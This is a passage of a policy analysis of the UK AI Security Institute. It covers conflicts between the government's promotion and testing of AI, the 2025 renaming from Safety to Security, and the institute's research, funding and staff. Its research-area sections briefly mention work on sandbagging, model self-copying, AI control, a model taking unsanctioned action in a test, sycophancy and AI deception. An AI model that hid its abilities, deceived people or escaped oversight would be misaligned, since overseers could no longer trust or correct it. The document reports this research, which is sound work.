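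Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK". By his account, one of the country's most senior AI testers had also helped to deliver its policy on data centres. He was probably giving her too much credit, since the government had announced the zones seven months before she became the prime minister's adviser, and ministers tend to be generous in farewells.

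She still has a role in both promoting AI and testing its dangers. Her new posts are vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit created in July 2026 to drive AI strategy and growth. She also has a new part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Henry de Zoete, who became the institute's director in August 2026, had also advised the government for years on AI, technology and investment, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

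Clifford's jobs overlapped even more. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* shows that he had sat on the institute's advisory board since November 2023, including while he wrote the Action Plan. On the day the plan came out, he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. In his terms of appointment, DSIT described him as the institute's vice-chair and did not expect that role to conflict with the new one. The overlap could as easily have helped the institute as harmed it, since he had recommended more money for a body he helped to run.

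DSIT took private financial interests far more seriously, as its rules for Hogarth show. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out an agreement between him and the department's most senior civil servant, with three main conditions:

- He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in a fourth, Stability AI. DSIT fixed the sale price at the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards.
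- He had to stay out of any decision to buy from a company in which he had a financial interest.
- He could not pass on confidential information from his government role to his outside interests.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope. DSIT listed 9 December 2025 as the end of his term as chair.

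These rules are strict and sensible, but the department's own conduct compares awkwardly with them. DSIT made Hogarth sell his shares in Anthropic because an evaluator should not have a stake in the company he evaluates. Then, in February 2025, the department signed a partnership with Anthropic from which it hoped to gain economic growth and better public services. A public gain is far more respectable than the private one Hogarth would have made, but it could still give someone a reason to hope that a test went well.

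Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, can manage many personal conflicts of interest, but it has limits. When Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026, he proposed to stay on as chair of ARIA. The government had already reviewed the arrangement, and he had agreed to step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Chi Onwurah asked in a letter to Narayan of 4 September whether some conflicts were too significant for recusal to manage (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying that he did not want his new job to become a distraction (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

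Her question was about one man and a different public body, but it is even harder to answer for a Technology Secretary. Hogarth could leave the room when Plural's investments came up, but a minister in charge of both AI investment and AI testing could not do the same without giving up one of those responsibilities.

### The argument for separating promotion from testing

The case against keeping the institute in DSIT can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

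1. The minister's success depends on attracting AI investment.
2. The same minister controls the institute.
3. An adverse finding about a company's model can cost the country investment.
4. Therefore the institute will soften its findings, or steer clear of the subjects most likely to upset a company.

The claim about investment is easy to support. When Kendall signed the Google DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) ended its press release by saying that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The press office put this at over £816 million a day, or £516,000 a minute, although that daily rate is actually about £567,000 a minute. In the progress report of January 2026, Kendall announced that the government had completed 38 of the plan's 50 actions and wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

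A Technology Secretary's career could also suffer if a model the institute had tested helped someone attack a hospital, because MPs would ask what the institute had found and what the minister had done about it. But such an attack may never happen, or may happen under a successor, while an investment announcement earns praise the same day. A press office also can't report how many attacks were prevented.

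Ministers controlled some parts of the institute's work much more than others. They could set its budget and remit, and Kyle reset its focus in February 2025, although he insisted that its work would not change. They also negotiated some of the terms of its access to models. The Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, is the British party to the Google DeepMind memorandum. Test results are much harder for a minister to control. By January 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff, many of whom could find well-paid work elsewhere if told to falsify a result, and the company concerned usually knows the result too. A minister who wanted less bad news could more easily delay a report or fund a different line of research.

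It is much less clear that adverse findings reduce investment. A company could retaliate, since the memoranda are not binding. OpenAI, for example, could drop its interest in Growth Zones after an embarrassing report without giving a reason. Adverse findings could also cause problems for the department even if no company retaliated. If the institute found a serious fault in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, while DSIT was using Anthropic to build the GOV.UK assistant, the department would have to defend its own choice of supplier.

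The companies' conduct suggests that they are not so easily offended. Google DeepMind had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023, and two years later it signed a wider agreement that gave the institute more access. OpenAI and Anthropic both included further work with the institute in their memoranda. A data centre also needs land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and these are likely to matter more to a developer than an unfavourable finding about its chatbot. Without a case in which a company cut its British plans after a test, the premise that bad findings cost Britain investment is plausible at best. But it can still affect ministers' conduct if they believe it, and DSIT's ministers had good reason to be careful with companies they were courting.

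The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. They show that a minister had a motive and some means to soften the institute's work, but not that any minister did so or that the staff would have gone along with it. The public evidence about the institute's findings mostly suggests that they were not softened. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. DSIT had signed partnerships with the companies that make both models.

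These results are much weaker evidence of the institute's priorities. If the institute had chosen not to study a danger because the subject was awkward for a partner, there would be no result to suppress and nothing for a journalist to uncover. For their joint research, the institute and Google DeepMind chose topics that suited them both. Each topic is worth studying, but nobody outside can tell whether the two passed over a better one.

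Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to favour one outcome but a duty to judge fairly. This does not prove bias, which is a distortion in the judgment itself. A judge who owns shares in a company must not hear its case, even if she would decide it fairly, and nobody has to show that she favoured the company first. Similarly, DSIT told Hogarth to sell without accusing him of going easy on Anthropic.

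By that standard DSIT had a conflict of interest, and its critics can object to that conflict without finding a suppressed report. To accuse the institute of bias, they would need more evidence. A draft that was softened after a call from the minister's office would be good evidence, as would a pattern of publishing bad results promptly for companies with no agreement and slowly for companies with one. The published memoranda and registers of interests contain nothing of that kind, but such evidence wouldn't appear in them anyway.

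### The case for keeping them together

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that growth and honest testing are compatible. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute's new name, it argued that the change would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". Clifford had made a similar case in the Action Plan, writing that good regulation and assurance could help an industry to grow. He cited Britain's cyber security industry and financial technology companies, which had benefited from supervised trials of new products. On this view, a minister who wants hospitals and banks to buy AI should want the institute to find the faults before they do. The GOV.UK assistant lends this view some support, since a department that is about to offer a chatbot to millions of people has good reason to want to know what is wrong with it.

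This is a good argument, but it is incomplete. Confidence helps adoption whether or not it is deserved, at least until something goes wrong. The minister therefore gains from testing that the public trusts, and only in the longer run from testing that is accurate. Clifford's examples don't resolve this problem, because neither involves a government laboratory testing a company's most advanced product while the same government seeks investment from that company. If the institute helps growth because people trust it, the argument may even favour separating it from the department, because people have more reason to trust a tester whose minister is not also trying to attract the company.

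A stronger defence is that closeness gave the scientists easier access to decision-makers. Researchers outside government can publish an alarming paper and wait months for an official to read it, whereas Leung could walk into No 10. According to the New York Times article, many governments lack the technical knowledge to police AI, and the institute brought people who had it into government decision-making. DSIT's specialist recruiters also helped to expand the institute's technical staff. The institute worked with DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre on a research programme for secure AI computing while the department was planning the data centres that might use it. An independent body could have written to the minister about the security of those data centres, but it would have had less chance to influence them early.

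Being part of DSIT may also have helped the institute get access to models. It had no legal right to them, and DSIT could offer companies things that a laboratory could not, such as sites for data centres, introductions across government and a serious hearing. The priority access in the Google DeepMind memorandum was part of such a deal. Without a connection to these deals, the institute would have had to ask for access on scientific merit alone. It had some success with that approach, since Google DeepMind began sharing models more than a year before DSIT signed any of the three memoranda. But access that comes with a wider deal can end when the deal does, which gives the institute another reason to protect the deal.

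Ministers can also influence scientists. An official who spends half the week helping the government win investment may come to see an awkward result as a problem for colleagues she likes and respects, even if she is honest and nobody gives her an order. There is no evidence that this happened to Leung, and her work at the institute may just as well have made No 10 more cautious. But the rules for Hogarth would not have caught such a conflict between two public duties, because they deal with shares and contracts.

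The last argument for a single department is that someone has to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, and it may as well be one minister with all the facts. If one department promotes AI and another tests it, each will tend to exaggerate its own side, and the prime minister will have to settle the dispute knowing less than either. A single Technology Secretary could decide whether a risk was worth taking and defend the decision in Parliament. Government handles many hard choices this way; the Health Secretary, for example, has to consider both the cost of a treatment and the patients who need it.

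A minister should make that decision, because scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk the country should accept for the sake of growth. But weighing risk against growth requires an accurate measurement of each, and the minister does not have to control the measuring. Kyle or Kendall could have decided to welcome a company's data centre despite a worrying test result, and taken responsibility for that decision, while the institute's scientists determined the result and decided when to publish it.

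## The 2025 change of name from Safety to Security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The initials, AISI, stayed the same. In the press release for the speech, he promised that the institute's work "won't change", but his department wrote in the same release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute had already worked on one of those subjects, so the two statements could not both be strictly true.

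### What the government meant by safety and security

The UK government defined both terms at the end of the 2023 founding paper. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and reducing "harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect anything from one person to the whole world. AI security was much narrower and meant protecting AI systems from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The government put both within the institute's scope.

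In 2025 Kyle and his department used "security" differently from those definitions, to mean the safety of the country and its citizens from crime and attack. They never defined the word, but they gave examples of what they called "serious AI risks with security implications". Under the earlier definitions the new name would have been a strange choice, because an institute for AI security would guard models against hackers and have no particular reason to ask whether a model could help someone make anthrax.

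| Case | AI safety, as defined in 2023 | AI security, as defined in 2023 | "Security implications", as used in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that is biased against women | Yes | No | No; the government ruled out a focus on bias |
| A model that helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes | No | Yes, a named example |
| Fraud with a faked voice or face | Yes | No | Yes, a named example |
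| A model that escapes human control | Yes | No, unless an attacker causes it | Missing from the press release, but Kyle included it in his speech and raised it with Parliament |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Yes, as a psychological harm | No | Not mentioned |

The word "security" also usually implies an adversary, whereas "safety" covers harm in general, according to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Engineers work on aviation safety because aircraft can fail by themselves, while airport security staff look for attackers. The group concluded that the institute would now deal only with harms that had a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about the pilot. Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the danger of AI running amok.

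The speech contradicts this reading, though it was a reasonable one for anyone who had only the press release. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed human control among the subjects the institute's scientists were researching, and warned that losing control of very advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". He was evidently not using the Center for AI Policy's definition either, because an escaping model involves no human adversary.

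Emotional dependence is harder to classify, because nobody is attacking the user, but the problem isn't one of bias or free speech either. The government had listed psychological impacts for early testing in 2023, and in 2025 ministers neither kept nor dropped the subject. Disinformation is also hard to classify. Kyle promised to protect the public from people who would use AI against "democratic values", which seems to cover a foreign state's fake news campaign. But a researcher who studies such a campaign has to decide which messages count as false or manipulative, which raises the free speech arguments Kyle wanted to avoid. Even biased hiring software could become a security problem if someone had tampered with its training data.

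Outsiders supplied their own definitions of "security". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the new name as a move towards protecting computers. Specialists don't agree on the meaning either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adopts a definition centred on cybersecurity and notes that some people now extend the term to national security strategy.

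### The founding paper and the texts of February 2025

Bias was part of the institute's purpose from the day Sunak announced it. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The founding paper, published a week later, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination for early evaluation, along with privacy harms and effects on democracy. Ministers expected this list to grow. The paper also suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

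The government described the institute's narrower remit in several ways, in a press release on 14 February 2025 and in Kyle's letter to Chi Onwurah and his written statement to Parliament on 24 February.

| Text | Bias and free speech | Loss of human control | Change or continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, November 2023 | Bias listed for early testing; free speech not listed | Listed for early testing | The subjects are "likely to expand" |
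| Press release, 14 February 2025 | The institute "will not focus on" either | Not mentioned | The work "won't change", but the announcement is a "reset" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February 2025 | The institute will not focus on "issues such as" these | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The new name "better reflects" the institute's focus |
| Written statement, 24 February 2025 | The work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias | Same warning as in the letter | The priorities are those the team has "always focussed on" |

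These seemingly small differences would matter to a researcher at the institute who wanted to test a hiring tool for bias. She could read the written statement as describing the team's main work, which would leave room for an occasional study of this kind. The press release set a rule for future work, and she would probably read it as ruling out her test. The letter was vaguer than either because "such as" left unclear what else the institute would not study.

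Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with the missing subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. These programmes are useful, but neither is an obvious replacement for a government team that tests the most advanced models and can get access to them before release.

### How far the institute had worked on bias and free speech

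Before the change of name, the institute tested models for bias and published the results. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes two experiments. In the first, staff repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with a newer and wider range of models. They gave each model the same prompts and took the first 12 pictures. The pictures were better than in the original study, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced people who were mostly not white.

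The second experiment was the institute's own. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with different hobbies, personalities and school interests, then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. They set up a language model to act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers tested career advice because it could affect how much a real user went on to earn.

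This work was modest, and its career figures come from one example. The institute presented it among the demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, and warned that they were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and "not to present robust evaluations research".

The staff already planned, according to the same document, to build on the bias work by concentrating on psychological effects and effects on people's beliefs. Chris Summerfield, who heads this research, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience, a background better suited to studying persuasion than discrimination in hiring. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written later but still under the old name, gives manipulated beliefs and unsafe advice as its examples of societal impact, and no longer includes bias. By then the societal impacts team had also begun to consider whether AI could enable crime.

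The founding paper and the institute's accounts of its testing before 2025 do not list freedom of speech as a subject. The nearest topics are disinformation, manipulation and trust in institutions. When the government announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, it ruled out work the institute had apparently never done.

Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was therefore nearly true of bias, because the staff had largely stopped working on it before he excluded it. But the remit did change. Until February 2025, the institute's leaders could have returned to bias whenever they thought it important, but afterwards they would have had to go against their own minister's announcement. The promise was not literally true of the rest of the work either, because the same press release announced a new team.

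Hogarth, still the institute's chair, claimed in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". Security was always a large part of the institute's work, but his own earlier report shows that it was never all of it. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) listed four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Misuse and safeguards are easily described as security, and autonomous systems fit Kyle's broad use of the word. Societal impacts are harder to describe as security, because Hogarth included in them how people are affected by talking to AI and what they use it for at work and at home.

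### What the government announced with the name

The main addition was the joint team with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse. The first subject named for the team was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government had announced earlier that month that it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for this purpose. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which criminals used live deepfakes on a video call to pose as bank officials and steal $25 million.

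The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The last of these would help it assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and military uses. This was not entirely new, because the founding paper had included a commitment to draw on experts from defence and national security.

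Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech, which suggests that he had Chinese models in mind. He said that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. A remit based on national security gives ministers a better reason to keep findings secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the institute is reporting bad news.

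MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) called the new role "broadened", while most critics called it narrowed. Both descriptions are fair, because the institute gained work on crime but was no longer allowed to concentrate on some social harms.

### Reactions

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected most directly to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The founding paper had named Ada Lovelace among the organisations whose work the new institute would build on. Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace's associate director, welcomed the work on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias, and he saw no clear plan for dealing with such harms elsewhere, according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’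 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI.

Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered Birtwistle's question about a plan. The two men also disagreed about public opinion. Kyle wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", whereas Birtwistle called it out of step with what people wanted. Neither cited a survey. They may have been thinking of different questions, since people can want protection from both terrorists and unfair software without having a view on which official should provide it.

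Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried instead about governments using advanced AI in defence, where an enemy could exploit its weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers. But she warned that "under the banner of security" it could give such systems superficial checks and approve them too early. She wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships". The institute's department had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the change of name.

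Some of the criticism went further than the texts support. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that the new name removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and made it harder for affected people to challenge its work. Bias was certainly one of those concerns, but ministers did not withdraw the founding paper's promise to work with civil society groups.

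Some critics of the announcement wanted a wider study of harm, but another, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the institute was already too concerned with risk. Its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, cared little about the label. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes its president, Brad Carson, as saying that "the work needs to go on".

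The government was the main advocate of the view that a narrower remit is clearer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever", and Kyle told his Munich audience that its staff were scientists and should not be politicians. This view has some merit. In the career experiment, giving richer and poorer teenagers different advice counted as bias, and deciding which differences are unfair is partly a political judgment. An institute with a few rare specialists also can't study everything, and staying out of arguments about speech gives its opponents less to attack.

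But choosing which risks are "most serious" is a political judgment too, and Kyle was content to let the institute make it within limits he had set. He could also have included bias and kept the remit clear, since a short list is easy to understand whatever is on it. The list in the press release also left out loss of control, which Kyle called potentially catastrophic on the same day.

### Three explanations for the new name

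Ministers themselves gave growth as a reason for the new name. The press release has "unleash growth" in its title, and Kyle called the changes a "logical next step" that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In Munich he assured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

This is good evidence of how ministers presented the change, but weaker evidence of why they made it. The government had already linked testing to adoption in 2023, under the old name, and Clifford had praised the AI Safety Institute in his plan for growth a month before Kyle renamed it. Dropping bias from the institute's work wasn't an obvious way to increase adoption either, because an employer considering hiring software has good commercial reasons to want to know whether it discriminates.

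The argument that Britain renamed the institute to please Washington rests mostly on timing and wording. On 11 February, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. One of his four priorities was removing "ideological bias" from AI, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration that week. Two days after the speech, Axios (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UK was about to remove "safety" from the institute's name. Politico then found that the wording on the institute's website had changed to match themes in Vance's speech, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025).

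Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) treated the change as a move towards American policy, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary, did the same nine months later. The reference to free speech is the best evidence for this view. British scientists did not need to be told to stop work they were not doing, but the phrase would reassure an American administration that suspected safety bodies of policing opinions. The government also had a practical reason to reassure the Americans, because the institute depended on American companies for access to their models. No published document shows that ministers reasoned this way.

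Other evidence suggests that American pressure did not cause the change. Officials had probably begun work before Vance spoke, because three days is very little time to agree a new team with the Home Office and prepare a ministerial speech, although they could have anticipated his views from Trump's first weeks in office. The government said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. A minister who only wanted to please Vance would also have been unlikely to call the loss of human control catastrophic in Munich. Britain was not copying an American change of name, since the United States did not rename its own AI Safety Institute until June 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, treats both new names as part of a general move away from catastrophic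 risk as the public theme of AI policy, but argues that each had an independent cause.

The third explanation is that the new name described the existing work more accurately. Much of the institute's record supports this. Its misuse research had concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber threats since at least February 2024, and bias had become less prominent in its published priorities. But the new name fits some of its other work less well. Research on how chatbots affect people's beliefs is not obviously about security, and the institute was still publishing on societal resilience and the oversight of AI in May 2026. This explanation also doesn't account for why the change came in February 2025, since "security" would already have been the more accurate word a year earlier.

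These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, the institute's work had already moved far enough towards security to make the new name defensible, and the change of administration in Washington made ministers want to use it. They presented most of their AI policy that winter in terms of growth. The date of the first draft would help test this account, because the American explanation would be much weaker if officials had proposed the name before Trump won the election in November 2024.

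## What happened to the institute's research, money and staff

In February 2025 Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, while several critics expected it to give up on social harms and on AI that escapes human control. Neither was entirely right. The institute dropped bias, took up crime and continued with most of its other subjects. It also published far more than before on keeping advanced AI under human control.

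### Research areas before and after the change of name

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, is the fullest statement of the staff's plans. It lists six areas of risk: cyber attacks, science that could also be used to make weapons, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. The staff chose subjects partly by asking whether a danger could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models made it much worse, and whether a government body was best placed to find remedies.

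The table sets that agenda beside the posts on the AI Security Institute's blog, its progress reports and its grant programmes.

| Research area | November 2023 to January 2025 | February 2025 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Tests of leading models; guidance on showing that a model lacks hacking ability | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025; simulated attacks on whole networks; estimates of how fast abilities are growing | Tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
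| Chemical and biological misuse | Tests of leading models; a method for judging AI as a scientific assistant | A priority, with details withheld; searches for weak safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic | Two studies of AI tools for biology |
| Criminal misuse | Early thinking in the societal impacts team | New team with the Home Office; tests of whether models help with crime; work on fraud and child sexual abuse images | No new study on the blog by late October |
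| Loss of control and alignment | Tests of AI agents; work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | Tests for self-copying and hidden abilities; research on control; the Alignment Project | Analysis of why a model took unsanctioned action during a test |
| Safeguards | Tests of how well they hold | Automated attacks on the best-defended systems; work with developers on repairs | A test of data filtering in biological models; proposals on developers' technical practice |
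| Persuasion and other social effects | Survey on human-like AI; first grants for society's resilience | Persuasion study in *Science*; studies of voters, flattery and productivity at work | No new study on the blog by late October |
| Bias | Two small experiments | Ruled out as a focus by Kyle; absent from the agenda | None |

The last column covers only about three months of blog posts, up to 26 October 2026, and one test result from December. An empty cell there may just mean that a study is still in progress.

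The institute continued to research loss of control over AI, although some critics thought it had lost interest. Less than a month after Kyle's speech it published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, on technical remedies for misuse and for developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. By May the staff had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. They planned further work on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. One team was looking for ways to keep AI systems honest even if they become far more capable than people. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appeared ten months after the change of name, has separate chapters on loss of control and on societal impacts.

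*Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, describes a move to a "clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025). The remit was clearer about bias, but it is hard to see how it was more focused, because the institute added research on society's resilience in 2025. Staff planned to track people's overreliance on AI, markets made unstable by many AI agents trading or communicating with one another, and threats to the economy from changes in jobs. Most of these harms can occur without an attacker. The agenda also covers the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots, which ministers had not mentioned when they announced the new name.

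Ministers usually described the institute's work as narrower than it was. In a written answer in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament. The staff introduced their agenda with the same list, but the agenda also covers society and human influence. Lloyd's list began with "including", so it wasn't false, but it left out a third of the institute's risk areas.

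Bias is the only subject in the table that disappeared altogether. The institute's own criteria might have excluded it even without Kyle's announcement. Biased hiring software can do widespread harm, but that harm doesn't require an advanced model, and universities and regulators can study it. The staff never had to publicly apply those criteria to bias, because their minister had already ruled it out.

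### The persuasion study in *Science*

On 4 December 2025 *Science* published its first paper from the institute, a study of what makes conversational AI more persuasive on political issues. More than 76,000 people took part, according to Beaumont. The researchers found that chatbots can change people's political views.

The institute continued to do social research after its name changed. Kyle had said that it would not focus on freedom of speech, but in September 2025 its scientists published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, which came close to the arguments about speech that he had wanted to avoid. Ten months after Kyle's statement, they were celebrating a very large experiment on political persuasion.

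But the staff may have planned the study under the institute's old name, since an experiment with 76,000 people takes a long time to design, run and get through a journal's review. If so, its publication shows that ministers let the work finish, but not that the institute would have started it after February 2025.

Later projects are better evidence that the team had not been winding down. In April 2026 the institute published a paper which found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depends on how the user phrases the question. RealityTest, which followed in June, tests in five languages whether an AI system admits to being one when asked.

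The researchers did change how they justified such work. The AI Security Institute's agenda describes a game in which a detective, human or AI, chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. The staff wanted to learn how well an AI could read and deceive people, abilities they called a "critical link" on the path to losing control of AI. They also planned to use their knowledge of influence to study how attackers might trick employees during a cyber attack. Both connections to security are real, but they would also have been useful to a team of social scientists in a body that had just put "security" in its name.

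### Alignment funding

The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research, which has very little to do with crime. The institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects.

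Some of the winning projects have little to do with ministers' immediate needs. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checking component's training discourages it from pursuing aims of its own, which should make deception less likely. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI, and physicists and computer scientists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

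The institute's other programmes were much smaller. In October 2024, under its old name, it opened its Systemic Safety Grants to study what happens when AI spreads through systems such as financial markets, health care and energy grids. It funded 20 projects, offering up to £200,000 for each. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on AI security and misuse, also offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Alignment grants could be as large as £1 million.

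Only part of the £27 million alignment fund is DSIT's own spending. The last £12 million came when a group of new partners joined, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charitable funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The institute has not said how much of the total came from British taxpayers.

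OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore helping to pay for a fund run by the body that tests their models. The grants go to outside researchers, so the companies were not paying the testers' salaries, and alignment research badly needs money. Still, a large donor can decline to give again, so the institute's alignment team had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI that it did not have in 2024.

The growth may also have been temporary. In February 2026 the institute promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason. The cause could be the institute's move to another department shortly before, but it could also be a shortage of partners or staff time.

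### Budgets and staff by year

The funding in the table is promised or planned. The staff figures cover different groups, so they show the direction of growth better than its exact rate.

| Financial year | Money promised or planned | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £100 million announced for the original taskforce in April 2023, with no split by year | One AI researcher in DSIT in June 2023; 14 in the Frontier AI Taskforce that autumn; 23 more joined between October and February |
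| 2024/25 | A commitment to maintain the taskforce's annual funding, on conditions | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Over 100 technical staff by January 2026 |
| 2026/27 | £60 million, plus any share of the £120 million added in October 2026 | About 100 employees in May 2026, or over 100 technical staff on the institute's own count |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, plus any share of the £120 million | No published target |

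The figure of 14 comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, and that of about 100 employees from the New York Times article in The Star. The newspaper's total should be larger than the institute's count of technical staff alone, so at least one of the two must be rough. The institute was still giving "over 100" on its website in October 2026, either because hiring had slowed or because nobody had updated the page.

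Pay limits how fast the institute can grow. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year in 2026, according to the same article. That is high for the civil service, but many of them had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures from 2025/26 onwards. The institute's budget was to fall from £66 million to £60 million and stay there for four years, a 9% cut before inflation. According to a footnote, the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Nine months earlier, ministers had accepted Clifford's recommendation to "continue to support and grow" the institute, but these figures continued its funding without any planned growth.

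Other parts of DSIT's research budget did better. ARIA's allocation was to rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, was to get about 13% more. Of the nine programmes in the department's table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The European figure was due to fall largely because old commitments were running out.

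The four years at £60 million a year total £240 million, which ministers announced more than once. In June 2025 they counted it towards the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same money appeared again in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, so adding the announcements together would overstate the institute's funding.

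The extra £120 million came from the Treasury in October 2026, after the institute had left DSIT. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the money's purpose as testing new systems and developing technical standards, but not the number of years it covers. The money would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £90 million if spread evenly over the four years of DSIT's plan, or to £120 million if spread evenly over two.

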